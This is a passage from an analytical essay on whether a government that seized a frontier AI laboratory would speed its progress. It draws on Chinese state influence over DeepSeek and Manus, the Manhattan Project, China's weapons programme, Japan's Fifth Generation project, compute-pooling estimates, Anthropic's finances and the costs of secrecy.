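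The Cairo Review describes several methods less direct than seizure, such as government purchasing, the allocation of computing power and partnerships with state-owned companies. It argues that seizure would become more likely if one indispensable laboratory resisted guidance, if a model caused a serious political or safety incident, or if a war over Taiwan threatened the supply of chips. It also finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in military work. In June 2025, however, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military.

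The state also tries to stop people and companies from leaving. Besides the reported limits on DeepSeek's staff, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Such advice protects secrets and makes it harder for foreign companies to hire these people, but it could cut them off from colleagues whose work they need to follow.

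Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and programming, became the best-known test of these limits. Its founders started the company in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry began a review in January 2026, and the *Financial Times* reported in March that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving the country. In April, China's main planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the companies to undo it. Beijing could still reach the company after its move to Singapore because the founders travelled to China and had developed the technology there. Blocking the purchase could not, however, make Manus's engineers more productive.

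### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

The most direct evidence that Chinese officials have slowed a laboratory concerns its choice of chips. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's after the company released R1 that January. DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's chips but kept running into technical problems. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office, but they could not complete a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. It had planned to launch the model in May but had still not done so by August.

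Three months is a long time in this field. DeepSeek could not solve the problem even with Huawei's experts on site, which suggests that nobody yet had the experience needed to make DeepSeek's methods work on Huawei's machines.

But the newspaper relied on unnamed sources and also reported that preparing the training data had taken longer than expected. Officials apparently encouraged the switch without ordering it, and DeepSeek had its own reasons to want a second supplier, since the United States could restrict Nvidia's sales at any time. Huawei also showed that its chips could train a very large model. In May 2025 it described a 718-billion-parameter model that it had trained on about 6,000 of them. Its engineers had designed the model and its software for those chips, while DeepSeek had spent years adapting its code to Nvidia's.

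The advice may look better over a longer period, because if American restrictions tighten, a laboratory that learned to use Huawei's chips early will be in a stronger position than one that did not. DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026 with support for Huawei's hardware. Chinese officials may have thought it reasonable to accept a few months' delay in exchange for a supplier that Washington cannot cut off, though DeepSeek bore most of the burden.

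### Chinese laboratories near the frontier

Heavy state influence is clearly compatible with rapid progress. Chinese laboratories are only about half a year behind the best American ones, according to tests by CAISI and Epoch AI. They have fewer and weaker chips than their American rivals, and their government registers their models, restricts some staff travel and can forbid the sale of the companies.

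This is a serious objection to the idea that researchers do good work only when the state leaves them alone, but a much weaker argument that a takeover would succeed, because in most of these companies the state has not replaced the people who choose the research. Liang Wenfeng still runs DeepSeek, which he founded. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, and its rival MiniMax both sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so their founders and many of their staff can become rich if their models do well. The Cairo Review notes that Chinese policy documents emphasise pay, recruitment and support for private companies, which suggests that officials know how much they depend on willing researchers.

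China also has several strong laboratories, so bad advice to one does not hold back the whole country. While DeepSeek was reportedly struggling with Huawei's chips, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and Alibaba kept improving its Qwen models, and anyone could download both companies' models.

It is hard to know how much the state's influence has helped or harmed Chinese laboratories. They might be closer to the frontier if officials interfered less, or further behind without public money for data centres and universities. American chip controls also widen the gap, while distillation from American models narrows it. China's record suggests that a home government can steer laboratories successfully if it leaves research decisions to willing people. A foreign state that seized a laboratory would have few of those advantages.

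## State research programmes with willing staff

The sharashkas and the deportations combined state control with coercion, so either control or coercion could explain their failures. State-directed programmes that scientists chose to join help to separate their effects. If willing scientists did good work under a government, state control alone need not ruin an AI laboratory, and the harder task would be keeping its staff willing.

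### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, with British and Canadian help. The army took charge of it in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. It cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009). An early estimate for 1942 to 1944 was about $148 million. At its peak the project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP, and more than nine-tenths of the money went on factories and bomb material.

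Employment on the Manhattan Project peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) estimates from personnel records that about half a million people worked on it before the war ended, because turnover was so high. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, about a fifth of the construction workers left every month, and three resigned for every one dismissed. Most workers did not know what the project was for, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*, so they were willing only in the sense that they had taken a job and could leave it. The scientists who designed the bombs at Los Alamos did know, but they were a tiny part of the total.

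### Contracts with universities and DuPont

The government did not seize the universities and companies it needed. Columbia, Chicago and the University of California ran research laboratories under government contracts, and the scientists worked for the universities. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, also wanted the chemical company DuPont to build and run the plutonium plants.

On 31 October 1942 Groves told DuPont's executives that no other company could do the work and that the outcome of the war might depend on it. The executives were reluctant because the company was already short of technical staff and the work went far beyond its experience. DuPont's engineers spent a week reviewing the research, and on 10 November the executives told Groves that regular production in 1945 was possible but unlikely.

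DuPont accepted in December, on terms described in the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*. The government would cover DuPont's costs, protect it from any losses and own the patents. Critics had called the company a "merchant of death" after the First World War, so it limited its fee to one dollar. It also insisted on complete control of the plutonium work. When the war ended, DuPont asked to leave, as it had said it would, and declined the Secretary of War's plea to stay. It returned in 1950 to build new reactors, again on condition that it had full responsibility.

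The US government was willing to seize businesses in wartime, as it did with coal mines in 1943. But miners already knew how to dig coal, whereas DuPont's engineers had to design a kind of plutonium plant that nobody had built. A company forced to take the job could have given many plausible reasons why it could not be done, which is probably why Groves spent weeks persuading DuPont.

### The dispute over uniforms

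In early 1943 Oppenheimer, the new director of Los Alamos, had to recruit scientists without telling them what the work was, where it was or how long it would last. Many of the best nuclear physicists were already working on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology or on other parts of the bomb project. Groves also wanted the scientists to join the army.

Oppenheimer, who is sometimes credited with keeping Los Alamos civilian, at first agreed to Groves's plan for a military laboratory. Two physicists at the radar laboratory, Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, objected when he met them in New York on 30 January 1943. Bacher recalled that they were "horrified", according to Seidel's *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*. They argued that military control would damage morale and that a laboratory whose staff had to obey their superiors would lose its scientific independence.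 Oppenheimer then warned James Conant, the chemist who oversaw the science for the government, that other recruits might change their minds too.

Groves compromised in a letter of 25 February that Oppenheimer could show to recruits. *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (Groves and Conant, 1943) promised that the laboratory would be "on a strictly civilian basis" during its first stage, under a contract with the University of California. Scientists would become officers when dangerous large-scale work began, in 1944 at the earliest, but nobody already there would have to accept a commission. When Bacher joined, he submitted a resignation that would take effect on the day the laboratory became military, and Groves never raised the subject again.

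The exemption went to the people with the most bargaining power. More than a thousand soldiers with technical training also worked at Los Alamos because the army had drafted them and sent them there. Younger scientists were also under some pressure, since men who left war research might be drafted. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, conscription worsened their alternatives without Oppenheimer having to threaten anyone.

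Even after the compromise, only 15 of the 33 physicists Oppenheimer wanted came. Rabi stayed with radar, which he thought mattered more to the war, and advised Los Alamos part-time. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, refused to release one of his staff. Oppenheimer had more success at Princeton, where the government had just cancelled a uranium project. Its physicists had worked well together and now had nothing to do, so they moved to Los Alamos as a group.

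### Dividing knowledge between teams

Groves wanted each person to know only what his own job required, a policy called compartmentalisation. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned over it in April 1943, telling him that it meant working "with three hands tied behind your back", as Seidel recounts in *Here's your damned organization chart*. The next month Oppenheimer started a weekly meeting where Los Alamos scientists discussed one another's work. Groves thought this was a serious security risk. Oppenheimer answered that people who understood the work would see why they had to keep it secret. Groves allowed the meetings for the sake of morale, but banned any discussion of other laboratories or of production schedules.

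The physicist Leo Szilard, who worked on reactors in Chicago, thought the policy had already seriously harmed the project. *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944), his notes for a meeting with a senior official, gives an example from Columbia. From the autumn of 1940, security rules limited what he and Enrico Fermi could discuss with Harold Urey, who was at the same university studying how to separate uranium-235. Szilard and Fermi had measurements that showed a small bomb was possible, but they did not realise this. British physicists, who could talk freely, worked it out and told the Americans in 1941.

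Szilard also complained about orders from people who did not understand the science. In September 1942 the Chicago laboratory was told to drop any reactor cooling system that could not deliver results by the spring of 1944. Some of the staff ignored this and kept working on water cooling, and DuPont adopted their design a few months later. Szilard wanted scientists to be able to spend 10 to 20 per cent of the laboratory's effort on ideas they thought essential, whatever their orders.

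Szilard was not a neutral witness. Groves considered him a troublemaker and possibly an enemy agent, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. Some of his technical predictions were also wrong. He gave the Hanford reactors little better than an even chance of running for long, and thought DuPont was wasting time and materials on safety. The first reactor started in September 1944 and shut down within hours because a by-product of the reaction was absorbing neutrons. DuPont's engineers had added about a third more fuel channels than the physicists' design required, and filling them got the reactor working. Szilard had underrated the engineers, whose role historians have since stressed. Goldberg's *Groves and the Scientists* (1995) calls the scientists' work crucial but only one of many critical components.

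Secrecy had one clear advantage for Groves. In February 1944 congressional leaders agreed to keep paying for the project while knowing almost nothing about it. Secrecy worked less well against the Soviet Union, which got a description of the bomb from Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos. The harm Szilard described is hard to measure, because nobody can know what the separated teams would have invented together. But his Columbia example is persuasive, since the British did reach the answer first.

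### The part played by refugees

Refugees from fascism helped to start the project and then did much of its most important work. Szilard, a Hungarian, helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt in August 1939 to warn that Germany might build a bomb. Szilard and his fellow Hungarians Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner felt responsible for alerting Americans to the danger, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010). Hans Bethe, who had lost his university post in Germany in 1933, led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Two more refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated in Britain in 1940 that a small bomb was possible. British officials had kept them away from secret radar work because of their origins.

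American officials were suspicious of foreigners too. In 1942 Groves drafted a request to intern Szilard for the rest of the war, but the Secretary of War would not sign it. A rule limiting work on the bomb to people born in the United States would have excluded Fermi, Bethe, Wigner and Teller. Security rules that excluded foreign staff could do similar damage to an AI laboratory.

The refugees had a personal reason to want Germany beaten. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb. Nearly everyone else stayed, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. By then only the war with Japan remained, but they were months from finishing a bomb they had worked on for years.

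### China's bombs, missiles and satellite

Mao Zedong approved a Chinese nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, after the United States hinted that it might use such weapons against China. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and put a satellite into orbit in April 1970. The political scientists John Lewis and Xue Litai estimated that the nuclear work up to 1964 cost 10.7 billion yuan, or about $4.1 billion. The total staff is uncertain, but Chinese accounts list more than 900 factories, institutes and universities that helped with the first bomb. Marshal Nie Rongzhen directed the research. From 1962 a committee under the premier, Zhou Enlai, could order ministries and provinces to supply whatever it needed.

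The Soviet Union trained Chinese specialists and supplied missiles and plans for factories, but withdrew its experts in 1960. China then relied heavily on scientists who had returned from the West. The best known was Qian Xuesen, who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 American officials accused him of being a communist and took away his security clearance. They then kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He left for China in 1955, during negotiations over captured American airmen, and the next year became the first head of China's missile research academy. The United States delayed his work for China by holding him, but got no weapons work from him during that time.

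In 1999 China gave medals to 23 scientists for these programmes, and all but two had studied or worked abroad. One of the two, Yu Min, led the theoretical work that produced a practical design for the hydrogen bomb. China tested it 32 months after its first atomic bomb, a shorter interval than the United States, the Soviet Union or Britain needed. Chinese scientists had known that such a weapon was possible, but not how to make one.

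Many of them had come home out of patriotism, but they were less free than the physicists at Los Alamos. The state assigned them to jobs, and they could not easily leave the country again. Some disappeared from their families for years.

Senior officials protected these scientists from the government's own policies. During the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Nie obtained extra meat, fish and soybeans for them. In 1961 he won approval for a rule reserving five-sixths of researchers' working time for research, to limit political meetings. The protection weakened after the Cultural Revolution began in 1966. In June 1968 members of a political faction beat Yao Tongbin, a leading expert on missile materials, to death, and Zhou then ordered guards for other key specialists. Zhao Jiuzhang, who had led the early work on the satellite, killed himself that October. China still got its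 weapons and its satellite, but a state may lose scientists to its own politics even when senior officials try to protect them.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers for artificial intelligence. It called them the fifth generation, counting vacuum-tube computers as the first. The ministry paid the whole cost of more than $300 million. The central institute, ICOT, started with about 40 researchers and later had around 100, on loan from eight computer companies and two public laboratories. The director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, wanted people under 35 because he thought they would be more open to new ideas.

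The project used logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from facts and rules that people give it. A computer told that all whales are mammals and that Moby Dick is a whale would conclude that Moby Dick is a mammal. ICOT planned machines with many processors that would make at least 100 million such inferences a second. The ministry hoped the machines would understand speech, translate between languages and give expert advice.

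By 1992 ICOT had built machines that roughly reached the lower end of its speed target, but they did none of their intended jobs well enough to sell. The ministry offered the software free to anyone.

The special hardware was part of the trouble. Companies were selling ordinary processors in such large numbers that they could afford to improve them every year, and a cheap workstation could soon run logic programs almost as well. The harder problem was that people could not write down enough facts and rules for a machine to understand everyday language, and faster inference did not solve it. Researchers elsewhere were starting to get better results by training programs on large amounts of data, but ICOT had committed to logic programming at the start and did not switch.

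State control was only one cause of the failure. American companies that sold specialised AI computers also collapsed in the late 1980s. The US government's Strategic Computing Initiative, begun in 1983 partly in response to Japan, spent $1 billion without producing the machine intelligence it had promised. ICOT's defenders could also say that it was a basic research project and that it trained many good computer scientists. But when the American companies failed, other companies with different designs were already doing well. Japan's computer makers also kept selling conventional machines, which limited the damage from the ministry's mistake.

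### How a frontier laboratory differs

| | Manhattan Project | China's programme | Fifth Generation | Frontier AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A working bomb | Weapons other states already had | Set in 1982, while computing moved on | Better models than rivals', year after year |
| Commercial rival | None | None | Makers of ordinary computers | Several other laboratories |
| Outside pay for staff | Similar university salaries | Little choice of employer in China | Secure jobs at their own companies | Very high |
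| Who had the capability at the start | Nobody | Other states | Nobody, though companies made good computers | The laboratory |
| Shared purpose in war | Strong | Strong fear of attack | None | Weak in peacetime |

The speed of progress is probably the biggest obstacle to state-run AI, because a model can lose its lead in months while a bomb stays useful for years. Stine's comparison of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon landings with American energy research partly supports this. From 1974 to 2008 the government spent $118 billion (in 2008 dollars) on energy technology, nearly as much as on the other two combined, and most people consider the results less impressive. Stine notes that the energy programme had several conflicting goals and had to produce things that private customers would buy. A state that wanted a model for one purpose, such as finding flaws in software, could set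 a clear test and be its own customer, so it would have a better chance of success than a state that wanted the best general model.

Commercial rivals would also make it harder for a state to gain capability from a takeover. Groves never had to worry that a company would build a better bomb or hire away his physicists. A home government could remove its domestic rivals by merging all the laboratories. Barnett and Scher (2025) describe such a merger, the "US National Project", in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* and consider it too dangerous. The government would then have no domestic competitor whose results could reveal a mistake like ICOT's, and it would still face competition from foreign laboratories.

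Pay would also make AI researchers harder to keep. A physicist who went to Los Alamos earned about as much as he had at his university, and most other jobs open to him were also war work. An AI researcher could lose a great deal of money by staying at a nationalised laboratory.

A state that took over an AI laboratory would start with a complete team that already worked well together, whereas Oppenheimer had to build his and got fewer than half of the physicists he most wanted. But a takeover would also take the company from its owners and possibly anger the staff, a problem the government didn't face when it built the atomic bomb, because it didn't have to take anyone's company.

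The absence of war is the difference most likely to change in a home government's favour. AI researchers who feared an enemy as much as Szilard and Bethe feared Hitler might accept lower pay and stricter secrecy. But even during a world war, Groves got DuPont's help by giving it control of the plutonium work, and got Bacher's by keeping Los Alamos civilian. A government that took over an AI laboratory might have to make similar concessions to the researchers, which would leave it with less control over the work than it wanted.

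## Funding, computing power and secrecy after a takeover

Researchers who worked willingly for a state would still need money, chips and electricity, and a state has advantages in supplying them. It can combine the computing power of several companies, prioritize a project's power stations and permits, and pay for research that earns nothing. Its intelligence agencies can also protect the results better than a company's security staff can.

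### Aschenbrenner's prediction

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national AI project in 2024, in "The Project", a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would be running some form of project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the companies would probably become something like defence contractors, without the government owning them. He believed security alone justified the project, because he doubted that a private company could stop Chinese spies from copying its methods and weights. He also wanted to bring the best scientists together and use every available chip.

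Some of his forecasts have held up well. He expected AI to bring in more than $100 billion a year for the big technology companies by about 2026. Anthropic alone took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $68 billion a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). He also expected AI to beat people with doctorates at solving problems. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, noted that OpenAI's o3 model was already outperforming such experts on advanced science questions.

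His political forecast is further from coming true. By December 2026 the US government had a voluntary accord and a new official in charge of superintelligence, but no laboratories had merged. The forecast still has two years to run, and he warned that the government would be late and clumsy, as it was in 1940 when Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 to study chain reactions.

The argument that only a state could afford the computing for the largest training runs is much weaker than it was in 2024, because private investors have paid for more than Belfield (2024), another supporter of a national project, expected. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, he argued for a joint project of the United States, its allies and the companies, and wrote that no start-up could raise the hundreds of billions of dollars that those runs would eventually need. Anthropic, founded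 in 2021, has since committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, though it will pay that over many years and may struggle to do so.

*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* makes the more general objection that the US government never set up a secret project to develop electricity, although every tank depends on it. The government buys electricity, steel and computing from private companies and is often not their largest customer. The comparison works less well for a technology that a government wants to keep from its enemies, but it does describe what the Pentagon did in 2026, when it signed terms with eight AI suppliers after losing patience with Anthropic.

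### The largest possible training run

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a national project could put about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations into one training run by the end of 2027. That is roughly 10,000 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and 500 times the largest run before July 2025. Berg and Ho were not recommending or predicting such a project.

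One of their calculations starts from money. The Apollo programme cost 0.8 per cent of American GDP at its peak, which would be about $244 billion a year today. Berg and Ho assumed three years of spending at that level, with four-fifths of it going on hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second for each dollar it costs, and they assumed that later chips would do 30 per cent better each year. They also assumed a run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds) that used 40 per cent of the chips' capacity, and less precise arithmetic that doubled their speed:

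0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹

One estimate is that American companies were likely to own AI chips equivalent to about 27 million H100s by the end of 2027, enough for 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. If the chips were all in one place, they would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. A power station that large normally takes around five years to build, but companies were already planning 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority.

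The two results are close because American companies were on course to spend about $230 billion a year on this hardware. A government spending as much as it did on Apollo would have bought about as much hardware as the companies were going to buy anyway. Much of the gain would therefore come from putting the chips under one organisation's control. Berg and Ho estimated that this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring its training runs forward by about a year.

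Congress did not start such a project in 2025, so three years of public spending can no longer be completed by the end of 2027. However, a state could still try to combine the chips that companies have already bought. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expected Microsoft's Wisconsin site to manage over 225 GPT-4-sized training runs each month by the end of 2027. That is about 750 in 100 days, so Berg and Ho's national run would still be about 13 times larger than any run that site could do alone.

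An AI laboratory's progress depends on better methods as well as more computing power. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods roughly tripled each year what a given amount of computing power could achieve. Suppose a merged laboratory had 4.5 times the computing power of the best single laboratory it replaced, and that its supply then grew no faster than the single laboratory's would have. At that rate of improvement in methods, the merged laboratory would lose its advantage in about 16 months if its researchers found no better methods, and in almost three years if they improved their methods at half the usual pace.

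On those figures, which are only illustrative, pooling could make up for a good deal of lost research. Pooling is probably the best reason to expect a takeover to speed up progress. Seizing one laboratory would not be enough, though, because the state would also need other companies' chips. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act might allow the president to monopolise the supply, but that lawyers dispute this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

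Engineers would also have to make the pooled machines work together. Anthropic alone uses four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Berg and Ho add that a laboratory cannot jump straight to a training run hundreds of times larger than its last one, because it first needs smaller trial runs, which take time however many chips it has. A war over Taiwan, which might be the reason for the takeover, could cut off the supply of new chips.

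Several of these advantages do not require a takeover. In June 2026 the federal energy regulator told all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. If such reforms shorten the wait for a grid connection, private laboratories will get their power sooner too.

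### How a laboratory pays for its chips

Laboratories pay for computing with money from customers and investors, and they commit to buying most of it long before they know their revenue. Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In the first half of 2026, less than a third of its computing spending went on serving customers. Most of the rest went on training and research, so customers were also paying to develop the next model.

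Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in that period came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future sales under contract, but $69.8 billion of its own purchase commitments fall due within 12 months. If half of its customers left, it would lose about $34 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, while its bill for chips would hardly change.

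Estimates of Anthropic's total commitment vary because they count different things. IBTimes UK describes an earlier Reuters figure of at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80 per cent of which Anthropic would owe whether or not it used the machines. MarketWatch reached $807 billion by including some spending that might never happen. The $895 billion figure comes from the amended November filing.

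Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its share sale in November raised about $79 billion, and AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Together these sums come to roughly $237 billion, enough to cover the next year's commitments more than three times over without any revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything, so the reserve would not last indefinitely.

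### From a dispute to a state rescue

jhallard argues that government pressure could ruin a laboratory's finances before officials had seized a single chip. In his account, slower work leads to departures, a falling valuation, a state rescue and finally bureaucracy. He calls it a thought experiment with invented details and real mechanisms. The events of 2026 provide a partial test.

His story begins with work slowing after the government forces the laboratory to retrain a model. There is no direct evidence for this, because the government never forced Anthropic to do any research. Anthropic kept releasing new models after the February order. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, but he blamed the quality and unpopularity of some of its models and did not mention the dispute.

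Staff then leave, which forces reorganisations that slow down much of the company. The evidence for this slowdown is jhallard's experience of one laboratory. Anthropic's founding shows that senior researchers will leave over a matter of principle. Its listing has made leaving easier, since employees could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day and most can sell the rest within 180 days.

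jhallard then expects a **falling valuation**, as investors realise that the government might requisition what they own. He thinks a public fight with the president and some prominent resignations would be enough to cause it. The fight happened in February 2026, though without a wave of resignations, and investors do not seem to have been put off. Nine months later Anthropic made the largest initial share sale on record, and the shares rose by more than a third on their first day, to a value of about $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Dario Amodei said that day that the money had strengthened the company's resolve, and that it would not bend to political pressure.

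The public also took Anthropic's side. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. Some users deleted ChatGPT because OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon. A few defence contractors stopped using Claude, and others waited to see what would happen.

This counts against the simple claim that a dispute with the government drives customers and investors away, but it is much weaker evidence about a takeover. People who downloaded Claude because Anthropic had resisted the government would lose that reason to use it if the government took over. App downloads also bring in little money compared with business customers, who care more about whether the service will still be available next year. Investors were buying shares in a company that the government had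 excluded from some contracts, which is a smaller risk than losing the company.

Anthropic's valuation still depends heavily on growth. At the offer price, the company was worth about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, close to the multiple of 25 that jhallard thought fragile. If customers expected slower progress after a takeover, the shares could fall sharply, and staff who had stayed for the money would have less reason to remain.

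In jhallard's account, a **state rescue** comes next, because the laboratory can no longer meet its commitments and its failure would hurt its suppliers. The government guarantees the laboratory's debts in return for seats on the board. The motive is realistic, since Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, and they also sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. But Anthropic has $237 billion and does not need rescuing soon, so this step is conjecture in its case. It would be more plausible for a laboratory with similar commitments and less cash.

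Finally, bureaucracy slows the laboratory permanently. Government guarantees bring audits, classified projects and security clearances, which divide the staff. Customers notice that the product is falling behind and leave. The laboratory has less revenue and information about how people use its models, so the next model is worse too. Wartime research provides evidence that secrecy slows people down, and Anthropic's contracts would allow its customers to leave. Nobody has yet seen a frontier laboratory go through the whole cycle.

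If a government seized an AI laboratory openly, it could impose clearances and reporting rules without waiting for a financial crisis, and customers could leave on the day it took control.

### What the state would have to pay

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. (Its reported net loss was larger, mainly because of an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares.) It therefore cost about $17.5 billion to run that quarter, or $70 billion a year at the same rate. If the customers stayed after a takeover, they would pay for nearly all of this, and the state would need to provide only about $2.3 billion a year.

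If they all left, the state could stop paying resellers' fees and marketing costs, and would not have to serve anyone. These made up about a third of Anthropic's costs in the first half of the year, on Tom's Hardware's figures. Assuming that the share was the same in the third quarter, the sum is:

| | $ billion a year |
|---|---|
| Cost of running Anthropic | 70 |
| Less serving customers, resellers' fees and marketing | −23 |
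| **Cost with no customers** | **47** |
| National Science Foundation budget, 2024 | 9 |
| National Institutes of Health budget, 2024 | 47 |
| Manhattan Project at its peak, as the same share of GDP today | 122 |
| Apollo programme at its peak, as the same share of GDP today | 244 |

Without customers, one laboratory would cost the US government about as much as all its medical research at the National Institutes of Health, and five times as much as the National Science Foundation. The cost could be higher because the government might still owe money for the chips that had served those customers, though it could use those chips for research.

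The United States could afford this, since $47 billion is about 0.15 per cent of its GDP. Keeping up the payments would be harder. Congress normally votes money a year at a time, while a laboratory has to order chips well over a year ahead and lease some of them for five years. The bill would also keep rising if the state wanted to match its rivals. Congress can spend very quickly in a crisis, as Aschenbrenner noted it did during Covid, but a state that relied on a crisis to fund its laboratory would have trouble funding it after the crisis ended.

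A country with a GDP of $1 trillion would have to spend nearly 5 per cent of it on such a laboratory. If it had seized the laboratory from another country, it would also lose most of the customers and probably the right to buy American chips. China could afford this, but it could not pool the 27 million chips in Berg and Ho's estimate because they are under American control.

### Secrecy and its costs

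Governments know secrecy better than any other part of a takeover. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which argues for much closer government involvement, claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. Outsiders cannot check this, but a well-funded intelligence service has strong reasons to attempt it. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had security good enough to stop organised criminals or a disloyal employee, let alone a foreign state.

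Researchers at RAND have defined five levels of security, from protection against amateurs to protection against the most important operations of the most capable states. An earlier RAND study applied these levels to model weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended them to methods. Methods are harder to protect because they may be in someone's notes, on a screen or in a conversation over lunch, while a laboratory can keep its weights on a few guarded servers.

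The lower levels of secrecy mostly require good ordinary practice and don't interfere with anyone's work. At the higher levels, researchers would work in shielded rooms cut off from the internet, could not work from home, would need permission to travel abroad, and might have to live on site. Some of the buildings and vetting systems would take years to set up, so a state could not impose the highest level immediately after a takeover without stopping much of the work. Anthropic took 18 months to obtain clearance to hold top-secret material.

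Clearances would also exclude some staff, since many researchers at American laboratories come from abroad. A rule as broad as the Commerce Department's June order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 could shut a laboratory's own foreign researchers out of the models they helped build. The government could grant exceptions, but vetting each person would delay the research.

Dividing the remaining staff into separate teams would be particularly awkward in AI, because people who know about the data, the chips and the settings have to compare what they see to find out why a training run went wrong. At RAND's highest security level, nobody may belong to more than one of the most secret teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several fields. Scientists on the Manhattan Project made the same complaint.

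Nobody knows how much all this would slow a laboratory. The experts whom RAND consulted generally agreed that strict security is expensive and may be necessary, but disagreed about whether the benefit justifies the cost. The study does not measure lost output. Its 20 workshop participants were mostly security specialists, and only one had expertise in AI research, so they were better placed to judge the threats than the harm to research.

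### Whether better security adds capability

Stopping a rival from stealing a laboratory's ideas does not improve the laboratory's own model. Suppose a laboratory gains 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index and a foreign rival, helped by theft, stays 7 points behind. Strict security then cuts the laboratory's progress to 11 points a year and the rival's to 9. After a year, the laboratory's lead has grown from 7 points to 9, but its model is 3 points worse than it would have been. A government that cared only about staying ahead of that rival might be pleased, but a competitor that did not depend on theft could overtake the laboratory.

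A longer lead would keep a seized model valuable for longer, and it might give researchers time for safety work, which was one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting one. But it would not hold back rivals who make their own discoveries, as Chinese laboratories often do.

Security could improve the state's own models in a few ways. It might prevent sabotage that would ruin a training run. An agency might let cleared researchers train models on secret data that it would never give to a company. If the government merged several laboratories into one secure site, their staff could share methods that they now hide from each other, though strictly separating teams would undo much of that benefit.

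A government can provide much of this protection without taking control. Sella Nevo, one of the RAND researchers, proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* a national effort to bring American AI systems up to the highest security level. The intelligence agencies could vet staff, test defences and warn companies about spies while the existing managers kept choosing the research. The precautions would still slow the companies' work somewhat, but companies could reserve the strictest rules for their most valuable secrets and let researchers who don't work on those secrets talk freely.

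## Whether automated research makes the staff dispensable

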